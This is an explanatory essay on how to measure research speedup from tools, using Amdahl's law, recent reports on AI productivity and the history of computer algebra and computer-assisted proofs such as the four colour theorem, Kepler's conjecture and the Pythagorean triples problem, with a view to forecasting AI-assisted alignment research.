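# What the history of computer-aided mathematics says about research speedup from AI assistants

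## What is a research speedup, and why look to mathematics for one?

A research speedup is the factor by which a given amount of research progress arrives sooner with a tool than without it. If a group would have needed two years to reach a set of results and a new tool gets them there in one, the speedup is 2. Speedups matter now because AI systems help with many kinds of research, including research on making AI systems safe, and anyone planning that safety work wants to know how much sooner it could finish. Mathematics is a useful place to look because mathematicians have worked with electronic computers for more than seventy years, first on calculations and later on proofs, and have left a record of what the machines did and didn't save them. That record has to be read carefully, because people use "speedup" for quantities that can differ almost twentyfold for the same tool.

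### Task, job and field

A task speedup is the ratio of times on one kind of work, such as solving an integral or searching the literature. A whole-job speedup is the same ratio for everything a researcher must do to produce a result, including choosing the problem, trying ideas that fail and writing up the one that works. A field speedup is the change in the rate at which a whole discipline produces results, whether people or machines produce them.

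Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours for a paper and spends ten of them on long symbolic calculations. If a program does those calculations in half an hour, the task speedup is 20. The paper now takes 90.5 hours, so the whole-job speedup is about 1.1. If only one mathematician in five does such calculations, and nothing else changes, the discipline's output rises by about 2%. The program's sellers will advertise the task speedup, although all three figures are correct.

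In practice, the gap between task speedup and research speedup can be far wider. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, observes that inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take a lifetime by hand, while a computer does it in a minute. Economists do this constantly, and computers have made it millions of times faster, but economics has not advanced anything like a million times faster.

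In AI companies, too, speeding up employees' work speeds up the field by less. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff using its model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if every employee did everything four times faster, AI research and development would go about 2.15 times faster, because experiments also need computing power, and the supply of that would not have grown. AI progress as a whole would go only about 1.75 times faster, since roughly a third of it comes from larger training runs. The exponents used to calculate these figures are guesses, and the post's best estimate of the actual staff speedup was closer to 1.55 than to 4.

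### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic that turns a task speedup into a whole-job speedup comes from computer design. In 1967 many engineers expected the next big gains to come from running many processors side by side. Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, pointed out that part of every program is bookkeeping that has to run in sequence. By his estimate that part alone would hold the gain to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing. Amdahl made the argument in words, and later writers put it into a formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor

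S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

To see why, suppose the old working time is 1. The part of the work that the tool doesn't help with still takes 1 − p, and the part it helps with takes p/s instead of p. The new working time is therefore 1 − p + p/s, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new, or 1/(1 − p + p/s).

For the mathematician above, p is 0.1 and s is 20, so S is 1/(0.9 + 0.005), or about 1.105. Even if the program calculated instantly, S would rise only to about 1.111, because the other 90% of the job is a bottleneck, a part of the work that stays slow and so limits the whole. If the program instead made half of the job 20 times faster, S would be about 1.9.

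The formula can also be used in reverse, which is more useful for judging a forecast. If a whole job speeds up by a factor of S, it takes 1/S of the old time, so a share 1 − 1/S of the old working time has been saved. A researcher who reports a tenfold speedup should be able to show which work used to take the nine of every ten hours now saved. If the tool is only 20 times faster, it has to be used on a little more than nine-tenths of the old work, because the accelerated work still takes some time.

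| Whole-job speedup | Share of old working time that has gone | Share of the job a 20-times-faster tool must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 79% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, done one after another. Researchers with a new tool rarely keep to the old list.

In the classic reply to Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) argued that people who get a more powerful computer seldom use it to run the same problem in less time. They choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the computer run for as long as before. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula would allow a speedup of between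 110 and 200. Gustafson reported speedups above 1,000, achieved by enlarging the problems.

Suppose the mathematician does the same, and still spends ten hours in every hundred calculating but does 20 times as many calculations. Without the program, that work would have taken 90 + 200 = 290 hours, so the same program that gave a speedup of 1.1 now gives one of 2.9. Which figure to believe depends on how much the extra calculations are worth.

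METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has shown that the speedup on the old tasks is the lowest of these figures, the speedup on the new tasks is the highest, and the gain in the value of the work lies between them. The speedup on the old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of moving time towards work that AI has made faster. The speedup on the new tasks is too high because it includes tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. METR calls the worst of these "Cadillac tasks", work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. In METR's example, an engineer splits the day evenly between documents and code. A tool that doubles coding speed yields a gain of 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. The gap widens when coding becomes five times faster, with gains of 67% and 200%, and under METR's assumptions the value of the work rises by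 124%. The ordering depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much the tool helps with each task, which are demanding assumptions.

The true speedup lies between these two extremes, depending on how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If extra calculation can never replace thought, the mathematician's program gives a speedup of 1.1 and Amdahl's formula is exact. Economists often start from the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a given percentage more of one input always makes up for a given percentage less of another. On that assumption, the speedup is 20 to the power 0.1, or 1.35. Jones reports an estimate for the median scientific or technical field that lies between these cases and would give a speedup of about 1.2. The estimate comes from differences among teams of people, so applying it to machines is questionable, but it suggests that the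 bottleneck view is closer to the truth than the figure of 2.9.

There is some evidence against the strictest version of that view, at least for programming. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what this implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else. Under Cobb-Douglas, each researcher's output rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If the other half of the job had been a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the tool was, because researchers would have had no use for more. An eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with that limit unless much of the new code is padding, which it may be. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, Kwa finds that the gain drops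 to around 2. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and the result is little evidence about work that involves no code.

Workers themselves report a difference between speed and value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high, since people in a METR study from early 2025 overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

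The formula also leaves out parallel work. Someone who runs ten AI agents on ten problems doesn't solve any one of them sooner, but gets more results each year. Redwood Research distinguishes making every employee X times faster from employing X times as many people, and considers the larger staff much less useful. Ten mathematicians can't work out ideas in parallel when each idea depends on the one before it.

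The formula fails most completely when a machine takes over a task from start to finish. If a program settles an open problem overnight with no mathematician involved, the field gains a theorem, but no mathematician has saved any time, so whole-job speedup does not count it. Field speedup can therefore be much larger than the speedup individual researchers experience, just as it can be smaller, as with regression. In Jones's model, the possible speedup depends heavily on the share of tasks that machines take over. In one version, where machines start out with a third of the research budget, infinitely capable machines that take over a quarter of people's research tasks could speed up progress at most fourfold. If they took over nine tenths, the limit would be 225-fold. New tools also create new work for people, which works against these gains.

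### Conceptual alignment research

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up this work often treat it as one activity. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt divides it into three types according to what automating each would require. Conceptual alignment research is "theoretical or judgement-driven work to improve our understanding of what we're aiming for", how to achieve it, and how to measure it. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once the aim is settled. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned.

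Suppose a company wants its next model to be honest. The conceptual research is to work out what honesty should mean for a system that can write fiction, play roles and summarise other people's mistakes, and what test would detect dishonesty. The empirical research is to compare several training methods to see which one raises the score on that test. The direct work includes searching the model's training data for examples that reward deception and monitoring the model while it trains.

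Many people's jobs include both conceptual and empirical research. Alignment researchers who run experiments usually design their own measures, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this is often the hardest part of their work. He counts it as conceptual because it poses the same problem for automation as theory does. An AI agent can run experiments and raise a score with much the same skills as in ordinary AI development, but deciding whether the score measures the right thing offers no "verifiable signal" of progress to train on or check against. A forecast for alignment research as a whole would average over both kinds of work and could be badly wrong about the conceptual part, which sets the targets for the empirical part.

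### Why mathematics

A forecaster who lacks direct measurements can turn to a reference class, a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. Software and AI development are a poor reference class for conceptual research, even though most of the recent measurements come from there. Code makes up a large part of the work, researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments, and Anthropic described the acceleration it saw in early 2026 as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

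Pure mathematicians don't need laboratories, recruit patients or wait for telescope time. Jones cites mathematics as a field where thinking is nearly all of the work, so highly capable AI could multiply progress enormously, whereas experiments would hold progress back in drug development or particle physics. Mathematicians can also generally agree on whether an argument is valid, so counting their results gives some measure of progress. Alignment theorists have no equivalent of proof, which limits how far the comparison with mathematics applies to their work.

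The record is also long. *Machine assisted proof* (Tao, 2024) traces it back to the logarithm tables of John Napier and others. Legendre and Gauss conjectured the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, from tables compiled by human calculators. About a century and a half later, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used early electronic computers to gather the data behind their conjecture on elliptic curves. In both cases the calculations led mathematicians to a conjecture but did not prove it.

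Most of the history since then involves four kinds of tool. A computer algebra system, such as Maple or Mathematica, manipulates formulas exactly, much as a calculator manipulates numbers. A computer-assisted proof relies on computations too long for a person to do or check by hand; the best-known early example is the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. A language model is an AI system trained on text. Mathematicians use it as an assistant for searching, calculating and drafting proofs, or have it work on a problem by itself.

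Language models may break the pattern of the older tools. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) call mathematics a suitable "sandbox" for studying how AI will affect the sciences. But they argue that earlier technologies mostly changed secondary parts of the profession, such as how researchers communicate their results. Modern AI can automate large parts of the creative process. In terms of Amdahl's law, the older tools raised the speedup s on a small fraction p of the work, while a language model could raise p.

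## How much time did computer algebra save mathematicians?

A pocket calculator can find that x⁴ + 4 is 85 when x = 3. A computer algebra system such as Maple or Mathematica can factor x⁴ + 4 without a value for x, and the answer, (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), holds for every x. A table of values could only suggest that x⁴ + 4 is never prime when x is a whole number above 1, but the factorization proves it, because both factors are then whole numbers above 1.

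Programs that differentiated formulas appeared in 1953, before the programming language Fortran, according to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*, a history by Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025). General systems followed in the 1960s, including Reduce and then Macsyma, which researchers at MIT and the research organisation MITRE began in 1968. Corless and colleagues estimate that these systems have about a million dedicated users today, but warn that this could be wrong by a factor of ten.

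Computer algebra software cut some calculations from years to months, and others from months to minutes. It probably saved pure mathematicians only a small part of their total working time. The evidence for that is indirect. It consists of one mathematician's account of his own work, some interviews and a survey, none of which timed a whole research project with and without the software.

### Delaunay's theory of the Moon

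The best-known saving is in astronomy. In the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Charles Delaunay set out to derive a formula for the Moon's motion that kept quantities such as the eccentricity of its orbit as letters, so that astronomers could put in better measurements later without starting again. Because the Sun's pull disturbs the Moon's orbit, the formula is a very long sum of sines and cosines. Delaunay simplified it through a series of changes of variables, each of which altered many of the remaining terms. In the preface to Davenport, Siret and Tournier's *Computer Algebra* (1988), Daniel Lazard calls this the most impressive calculation done with pencil and paper. It took Delaunay ten years, and checking it took another ten. The main formula fills 128 pages.

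Around 1970 André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom, at Boeing's research laboratories, redid Delaunay's calculation by computer. They used a newer method and went well beyond his precision, aiming to calculate the mean distance to the Moon to within about ten metres. Deprit (1996), in *L'Algèbre symbolique en mécanique céleste*, recalls that one stage of the calculation ran continuously for 28 hours on an IBM 360-44.

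The 28 hours are the computer time for a single stage, while Delaunay's twenty years cover his entire project, so comparing them overstates the speedup. *Future Directions for Research in Symbolic Computation* (Boyle and Caviness, 1990), the report of a 1988 workshop in Washington, quotes the relativity researcher M. A. H. MacCallum, who put the machine version at about nine months, including writing the software from scratch. Using his figure, the speedup is about 27, far below what the computer time suggests but still enormous for a whole project. By the formula in the last section, the computer must have eliminated about 96% of the old working time. This was possible because Delaunay's job consisted almost entirely of doing and checking algebra.

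Other famous figures leave out the programming. The table takes six months of work to be 1,000 hours.

| Calculation | By hand | By machine | Ratio | What the machine figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay's theory of the Moon | 20 years | 9 months | 27 | Calculation and writing the software |
| First published use of Reduce | 6 months | 15 minutes | 4,000 | Computer time |
| Curvature of the Bondi metric, in general relativity | 6 months | 4 minutes (1967) | 15,000 | Computer time |

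MacCallum added that by the mid-1980s the Bondi calculation took as little as eight seconds. That was thirty times faster than the earlier four minutes, but it saved a physicist only about four more minutes.

The new theory of the Moon needed checking too. An independent check by computer would have meant another major programming effort, so the Boeing team compared its formulas term by term with Delaunay's. This was harder than expected because the two theories used different variables, and the team had to convert its own results into Delaunay's form, since his existed only in print. *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris* (Deprit, Henrard and Rom, 1971) proposes 101 corrections to Delaunay's formulas: 49 in the Moon's longitude, 45 in the latitude and seven in the slow turning of the orbit. The team called the errors "relatively very few". In the longitude, only 38 of 460 trigonometric terms contained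 a mistake. The list is incomplete because the team set aside the highest-order terms that Delaunay had added to the longitude. Another astronomer had reported in 1901 that most of those were wrong, and the team's spot checks supported this.

The program was tested against Delaunay's twenty years of handwork and corrected errors in it. Deprit writes that the exercise restored Delaunay's prestige and proved what symbolic algebra could do, but added little to the theory of the Moon. When the team tried to include the effect of the Earth's flattened shape, the number of terms grew so large that they gave up. Better methods and machines later brought more progress. Boyle and Caviness report that by 1990 a large computer could solve the basic lunar problem in under half an hour, and that astronomers had a theory that included the pull of the planets and matched the precision of their observations.

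### What Odlyzko used Macsyma for

Few mathematicians have a job like Delaunay's. Andrew Odlyzko's *Application of Symbolic Mathematics to Mathematics* (1985) gives more typical examples from more than ten years of using Macsyma and similar programs, and describes what the computer contributed to each. Odlyzko, then at Bell Laboratories, chose the examples to argue that the software is mainly useful for suggesting and testing ideas, so they are not a representative sample of mathematicians' work.

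Programs that could solve difficult integrals were one of computer algebra's proudest achievements, but by 1985 Odlyzko had made no serious use of them. The integrals he met were either easy enough to do by hand or from a table, or so hard that Macsyma failed on them too. The programs could speed up integration greatly, but this saved him almost no time because he almost never had an integral that was hard to do by hand and that Macsyma could solve.

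A computer completed one step in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. John Thompson had shown that a certain family of groups was unique if each of a series of finite number systems contained an element that made a particular expression nonzero. Enrico Bombieri proved that such an element exists in all but a finite number of cases, and a program calculated the remaining ones. Almost any element was likely to work, so the program picked one at random and evaluated the expression.

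Odlyzko wrote the Macsyma program in a fraction of an hour, and found a bug in Macsyma along the way. A few small cases showed that the full run would take several days on the MIT machine he was using as a guest, so he spent a day or two writing a special Fortran program, which finished in a few hours. The calculation completed the proof but did not help explain why the statement was true.

Macsyma saved Odlyzko time in his doctoral thesis on discriminants, numbers that measure the size of certain number systems. His argument needed several polynomials never to fall below zero over a given range. Macsyma could check this directly because it could count exactly how often a polynomial crosses zero in an interval. Odlyzko used it to find out which polynomials would work, and found more bugs along the way. He then spent some of the time he had saved writing a proof that a reader could check on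 paper, without a program. For example, one polynomial includes the terms −389v² − 401v and the constant 325. Between v = 0 and v = 1/2, 389v² + 401v never exceeds 325, so those two terms can't pull the total below zero. Other negative terms are offset in the same way.

In counting 2,3-trees, the computer provided only an insight. Programmers use these trees to store records. Every branching point splits into two or three, and all the leaves are at the same depth. Mathematicians already knew that the number of trees with n leaves grows roughly like φⁿ/n, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Odlyzko first tried to prove the natural guess, that the count divided by φⁿ/n approaches a constant, but the proof did not work.

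The next step was to let Macsyma calculate. Replacing each leaf of a tree by two or three new leaves produces the next larger generation of trees, and so the function f that encodes all the counts satisfies

f(z) = z + f(z² + z³)

Odlyzko used this equation to calculate f to high precision near z = 1/φ, the point that controls how fast the counts grow. The numbers, together with some theory about repeating the step from z to z² + z³, suggested that the guess was false. The ratio never settles but keeps rising and falling, returning to nearly the same value each time n grows by a factor of 4 − φ, or about 2.38. Odlyzko then proved this by ordinary means, and nothing in the published proof shows that he had used a computer. He thought the result could have been found without one, but that the work would have been harder and taken longer.

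His work with a colleague on strings of letters went the same way. They wanted to know how many strings of a given length avoid a given word. Of the eight strings of three binary digits, five avoid 11 but only four avoid 10. The difference arises because 11 can overlap itself, as it does in 111, and 10 can't. The pair began with a laborious method that built a small abstract machine for each forbidden word and extracted a formula from it, and they had Macsyma do the algebra. The formulas came out far simpler than expected. For an alphabet of q letters, all of them had the form

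F(z) = z·A(z) / (1 + (z − q)·A(z))

where the coefficient of 1/zⁿ in F gives the number of strings of length n, and A is a short polynomial recording how the forbidden word overlaps itself. For 11 it is 1 + z, and for 10 it is z. Once they had seen so neat a pattern, the two were sure that a simple proof existed, and they soon found one a couple of lines long. Macsyma is no help in following that proof. They might have reached the formula by hand, Odlyzko wrote, but it would have taken them "a lot longer".

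When the same project later needed algebra with letters in the exponents, the software could work out particular cases, which suggested the general form. The messy proof of the general case was done by hand.

Odlyzko called computer algebra systems a "bigger scratchpad", a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician Paul Halmos. Odlyzko said they make research "somewhat more efficient and much more pleasant", and he predicted that they would not change its basic nature.

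### Finding conjectures by calculation

The work on the trees and strings is an example of experimental mathematics, in which a mathematician calculates many cases to find a conjecture and then proves it in the usual way. The tables of primes that led to the prime number theorem served the same purpose before computers.

This use is hard to fit into a simple calculation of time saved. In Amdahl's formula, a faster calculator shortens only the hours spent calculating, but an experiment can also shorten the thinking. Odlyzko had been trying to prove a false statement, which no amount of faster algebra would have made possible, and he was helped by finding out that it was false.

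In the last section, a program cut a 100-hour project to 90.5 hours. Suppose the mathematician also uses it to find out early that a conjecture is wrong, which saves twenty hours of failed proofs. The project then takes 70.5 hours, and the speedup rises from 1.1 to about 1.4. Twenty of the 29.5 hours saved come from avoiding those proofs.

The gain is also hard to find in published papers. Boyle and Caviness quote MacCallum saying that a brute-force calculation may suggest an elegant analysis, and that the resulting paper may not mention the calculation. Counting papers that cite Macsyma or Maple would therefore miss many of the cases Odlyzko considered most important.

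### What the software cost its users

Users had to spend some of the time they saved on the software itself, partly to guard against bugs. Two of Odlyzko's four projects turned up bugs in Macsyma. For the group problem, he and another mathematician ran the calculation independently, and he checked some of the Fortran output against Macsyma. Boyle and Caviness described symbolic software as "large, sophisticated, and error prone". Hand calculation was no safer, as Delaunay's errors show, but a mathematician can usually retrace a colleague's algebra line by line, while a program's inner steps are hidden.

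Users also had to spend time translating their problems into a form the program could accept. Odlyzko felt lucky that this took him little effort, because his questions were already mathematical. Researchers in other fields had more translating to do. In the early 1960s, a user had to type an exponent as the letter P, and one program's output could run to 700 symbols.

People also had to know that the software existed. At the 1988 workshop, experts complained that no system had a particular feature, then learned that one they weren't using had it. Someone who regularly gave talks on the subject to scientists and engineers estimated that 80% to 90% of the audience had never heard of it. Boyle and Caviness found the systems too hard to use and their documentation "often unintelligible". They also state that symbolic computation raises the productivity of scientists and engineers, but they support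 this with examples of successful calculations, not measurements of how long research took. Their report was written to win more funding for the field, so the productivity claim should be treated with care, but they had little reason to exaggerate the software's faults.

Many of these difficulties eased over time. Maple and Mathematica run on an ordinary laptop, so mathematicians no longer have to queue for a shared machine, as they did at MIT. If expense and inconvenience had been the main obstacles, mathematicians should have come to rely heavily on the software once it became cheap and convenient.

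### How much mathematicians came to use it

Bunt, Terry and Lank (2009), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that computer algebra played only a minor role in the work of nine mathematicians in a research setting. The three researchers, who study how people use computers, had expected it to be central.

They give four reasons. Mathematicians need to explain their results, but the software didn't show how it reached them. It required exact, formal input, one command at a time, which doesn't suit someone who is still working out what to ask. Mathematicians also think with diagrams and margin notes and like to edit formulas in place, but a command line allows none of this. Finally, they often work together, especially at the start of a problem, but the software was built for one person.

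Three of these problems are design faults that a better program could correct, while the fourth, the lack of explanation, is a matter of what counts as mathematics. A sample of nine people is too small to show how common the problems are, but the finding agrees with Odlyzko's account from a quarter of a century earlier, even though he was an enthusiast.

In a survey published in 2018, 43% of the 302 Canadian mathematicians who responded used programming in their research, according to *How Disciplinary Norms Influence Mathematicians' Views of Programming in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Olsen and Odden, 2026). That is wide use, but the figure doesn't measure use of computer algebra. It may leave out mathematicians who compute integrals in Maple and don't count that as programming, and it may include some who write simulations but never work with symbolic formulas.

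The two findings are compatible, because this kind of survey counts users without measuring how much of their work depends on the tool. Olsen and Odden's own interviews show how widely that can vary. In 2023 they spoke with 15 mathematicians at the University of Oslo, which has included programming in its science degrees for more than twenty years, so lack of exposure is unlikely to explain low use there.

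Five of the 15 participants worked on abstract problems with traditional tools. Almost all of them had tried some numerical exploration, but only one did it regularly, and he hesitated to call his short pieces of code programming. Three others also worked on abstract problems but relied on computation, in some cases on supercomputers. One of them said that being able to compute more examples "makes a huge difference for me". The remaining seven worked on problems with practical applications, and all of them were skilled programmers. The researchers chose participants for their contrasting views, so the group sizes don't show how common each group is. But the differences between the groups suggest that an average speedup would be too high for most of the traditional group and too low for the people who build their research around computation.

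One of the Oslo interviewees checked conjectures numerically but said most of his colleagues didn't, even though they knew it would probably give them new insight. This is harder to explain by poor software. Some of the traditional group saw computing as useful but incidental to their goal of proving theorems. They also tended to choose problems that their existing tools could solve, and to change problems when the tools failed. Mathematicians who work this way seldom face the long calculations that a computer would shorten.

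Combining the survey with the example above gives a rough estimate of the effect on the whole field. If 43% of mathematicians gained a speedup of between 1.1 and 1.4, and the others gained nothing, total output would rise by between 5% and 18%. This gives only a sense of scale, because the hours in the example are invented and the survey asked about programming in general. The estimate also leaves out any result that nobody could have reached by hand, however long they worked. Odlyzko put the group calculation in that class, and such results have no earlier working time to compare with.

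## What did computer-assisted proofs add that people could not do by hand?

The group calculation that Odlyzko helped with was a small computer-assisted proof. A human argument reduced an infinite question to a finite list of cases, and a program worked through the list. From the 1970s, mathematicians used the same method on famous problems that nobody had solved by hand. These proofs are the best evidence that computers did more for mathematics than save time, but they are the hardest to express as a speedup.

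### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of England's counties and found that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four are enough for every map. There are infinitely many maps, so colouring them one by one could not prove that four are always enough. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how mathematicians reduced the question to a finite number of cases.

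Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. If this map contained a country with three neighbours, one could shrink that country to nothing, colour the rest with four colours and put it back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the map wouldn't need five. The map therefore can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call a country, or a cluster of countries, reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

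Colouring a country with four neighbours takes an extra step if the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. The trick is to take the connected patch of red and green countries that contains the red neighbour, and swap the two colours throughout it. If the patch doesn't include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the country. If it does, the patch separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the patch that contains the blue neighbour must free blue.

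Alfred Kempe, who invented the swap, also showed in 1879 that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. His proof worked for countries with up to four neighbours, and he thought it worked for five as well. Eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that the five-neighbour case failed because Kempe had made two swaps at once, and they can interfere with each other.

To repair the proof, mathematicians had to use a list of larger clusters of countries, called configurations, in place of the country with five neighbours. The list had to be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of its configurations, and each configuration had to be reducible.

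Heinrich Heesch found a way to prove that a list is unavoidable, now called discharging. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k. A formula of Euler's implies that the charges on any map add up to 12. Suppose that a map has no country with fewer than five sides, and that no five-sided country touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Each five-sided country starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth to each of its neighbours, which all have at least seven sides, so it ends with 0. A seven-sided country starts at −1 and would need six five-sided neighbours to rise above 0, but then two of the six would touch. A country with eight or more sides would stay below 0 even if all its neighbours had five sides. No country ends with a positive charge, so the charges can't add up to 12. Every map must therefore contain a country with fewer than five sides or one of the two forbidden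 pairs.

Those pairs were not known to be reducible, so the real list had to be far longer. Testing a configuration means checking every colouring of the ring of countries around it. For a diamond of four five-sided countries, the ring has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 extend after colour swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings.

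Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken began work in late 1972 and finished in June 1976. Their discharging argument had 487 rules, and they checked about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using software written partly by a student, John Koch. The first version of the proof listed 1,936 configurations, which Appel and Haken cut to 1,482 for publication by removing duplicates and configurations that contained smaller ones.

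The computers ran for about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, while the human work took three and a half years. Appel and Haken credited their success to spending nine-tenths of their time on finding an unavoidable list and one-tenth on reducibility, while their rivals did the opposite. They also used the computer to look for the list, changing the program or the discharging method about every two weeks after seeing the output. They recalled that its strategies were often "far more clever than those we would have tried". The computer therefore helped find the reduction as well as check the cases, although Appel and Haken did the final discharging by hand.

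### Kepler's conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. A packing has infinitely many balls, so the problem has infinitely many variables. László Fejes Tóth proposed a way to reduce it to finitely many in 1953, and in 1964 he suggested using computers.

*An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 1998) describes the reduction that finally worked. Thomas Hales divided space into star-shaped regions, one around each ball, and gave each region a score. If no region can score above a certain limit, no packing can be denser than Kepler's. This turned the question into a problem about a single ball and its near neighbours, with nearly 150 variables.

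A program listed about 5,000 arrangements of neighbours that might break the limit. Finding the highest score for an arrangement is a very hard problem, so Hales replaced it with a simpler linear problem that can only overestimate the score. If the overestimate stays within the limit, the arrangement cannot break it. This left fewer than 100 arrangements, which Hales eliminated one at a time. The proof used nearly 100,000 linear problems, each typically with 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints.

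Hales had published earlier attempts to prove the Kepler conjecture but set the problem aside after running into severe technical difficulties. He began again in 1994 with a new way of dividing space and finished in 1998 with Samuel Ferguson. Computer calculation replaced more and more of the conventional argument, until nearly every part of the proof depended on it. Hales's own programs come to more than 50,000 lines, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The full proof did not appear in print until 2006, according to *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015), which describes how Hales and others later checked all of it with proof assistants.

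### Pythagorean triples

Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

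The reduction here is almost trivial, since if no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825, none works for all numbers. The hard part was the search, for which Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions or proves that none exists. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two conditions, that at least one of its three variables is true and that at least one is false. A 19-line program generates the conditions for all the triples.

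After simplification, 3,745 variables remained. The number of possible colourings has more than 1,100 digits, but a solver doesn't have to try them all. Once it makes 3 and 4 red, 5 has to be blue, and that may force the colours of other numbers until a contradiction appears. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million parts and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, using 35,000 hours of processor time. Their first version would have needed about 300,000 hours, and they reduced this by manually adjusting the rules for choosing which number to colour next.

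The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The team published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can rebuild the proof. Rebuilding it takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking it takes another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a stricter check by a program that has itself been proved correct. That check took 2,608 processor days, nearly twice as long as finding the original proof.

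| Proof | Human work | Work done by machine | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, 1976 | About 3.5 years | About 2,000 configurations | 1,200 hours |
| Kepler, 1998 | About 4 years, after earlier attempts | About 5,000 arrangements and nearly 100,000 linear problems | Hales gives no total |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Heule and colleagues give no figure | A million subproblems | 35,000 processor hours |

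A 2016 processor core did far more computing in an hour than a 1976 mainframe, so the last column's 29-fold increase in hours from the first proof to the third understates the increase in calculation.

### A speedup with no starting time

Nobody knows how long these proofs would have taken without a computer, so their overall speedup can't be calculated. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's work on one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person five years of 40-hour weeks, or about 10,400 hours. They gave the slower of their two main computers at most 90 minutes for each configuration, so the speedup on that task was at least about 7,000. But the computer didn't save anyone 10,400 hours, because nobody would have done that work by hand. Without a computer, Haken would have worked on something else. He had announced that he was giving up on the problem when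 Appel offered to do the programming.

Another approach is to ask how long mathematicians would have waited for a proof of the four color theorem that needed no computer. They are still waiting, because every correct proof so far uses one, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). Counting from late 1972, Appel and Haken needed about 3.6 years, and the wait for a proof by hand has lasted 54 years, so the speedup is at least 15. The same calculation in 1996 would have given about 7. The figure doubled because time passed, so it doesn't measure how useful the computer was in 1976. Calling the speedup infinite doesn't help either, since a single infinite value makes any average infinite.

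Without computers, the four color theorem might not have been proved at all. In March 1976 the University of Illinois bought a more powerful computer, which Appel and Haken believed saved them two years. By that estimate, the new computer made the whole project about 1.6 times as fast. Other mathematicians were also close to a proof. Frank Allaire expected to complete his within months, and Walter Stromquist's was about a year away, so the theorem would probably have been proved only a little later without Appel and Haken.

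A forecaster can still ask how many such results there were, how much of mathematics they touched and what they led to. There seems to be no reliable count of computer-assisted proofs.

The method suits problems that someone can reduce to a finite check small enough for existing machines. Appel and Haken's check was only just small enough. Early work had suggested that they would need configurations with rings of up to 18 countries, and they calculated that a thousand configurations of that size would take about eleven years on a fast computer. Their improved discharging method kept the rings to 14 or fewer. Heule and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for any number of colours, but a computation like theirs settles only one number of colours at a time. Most of mathematics consists of general statements of this kind, and a faster machine doesn't help prove them until someone reduces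 them to a finite check.

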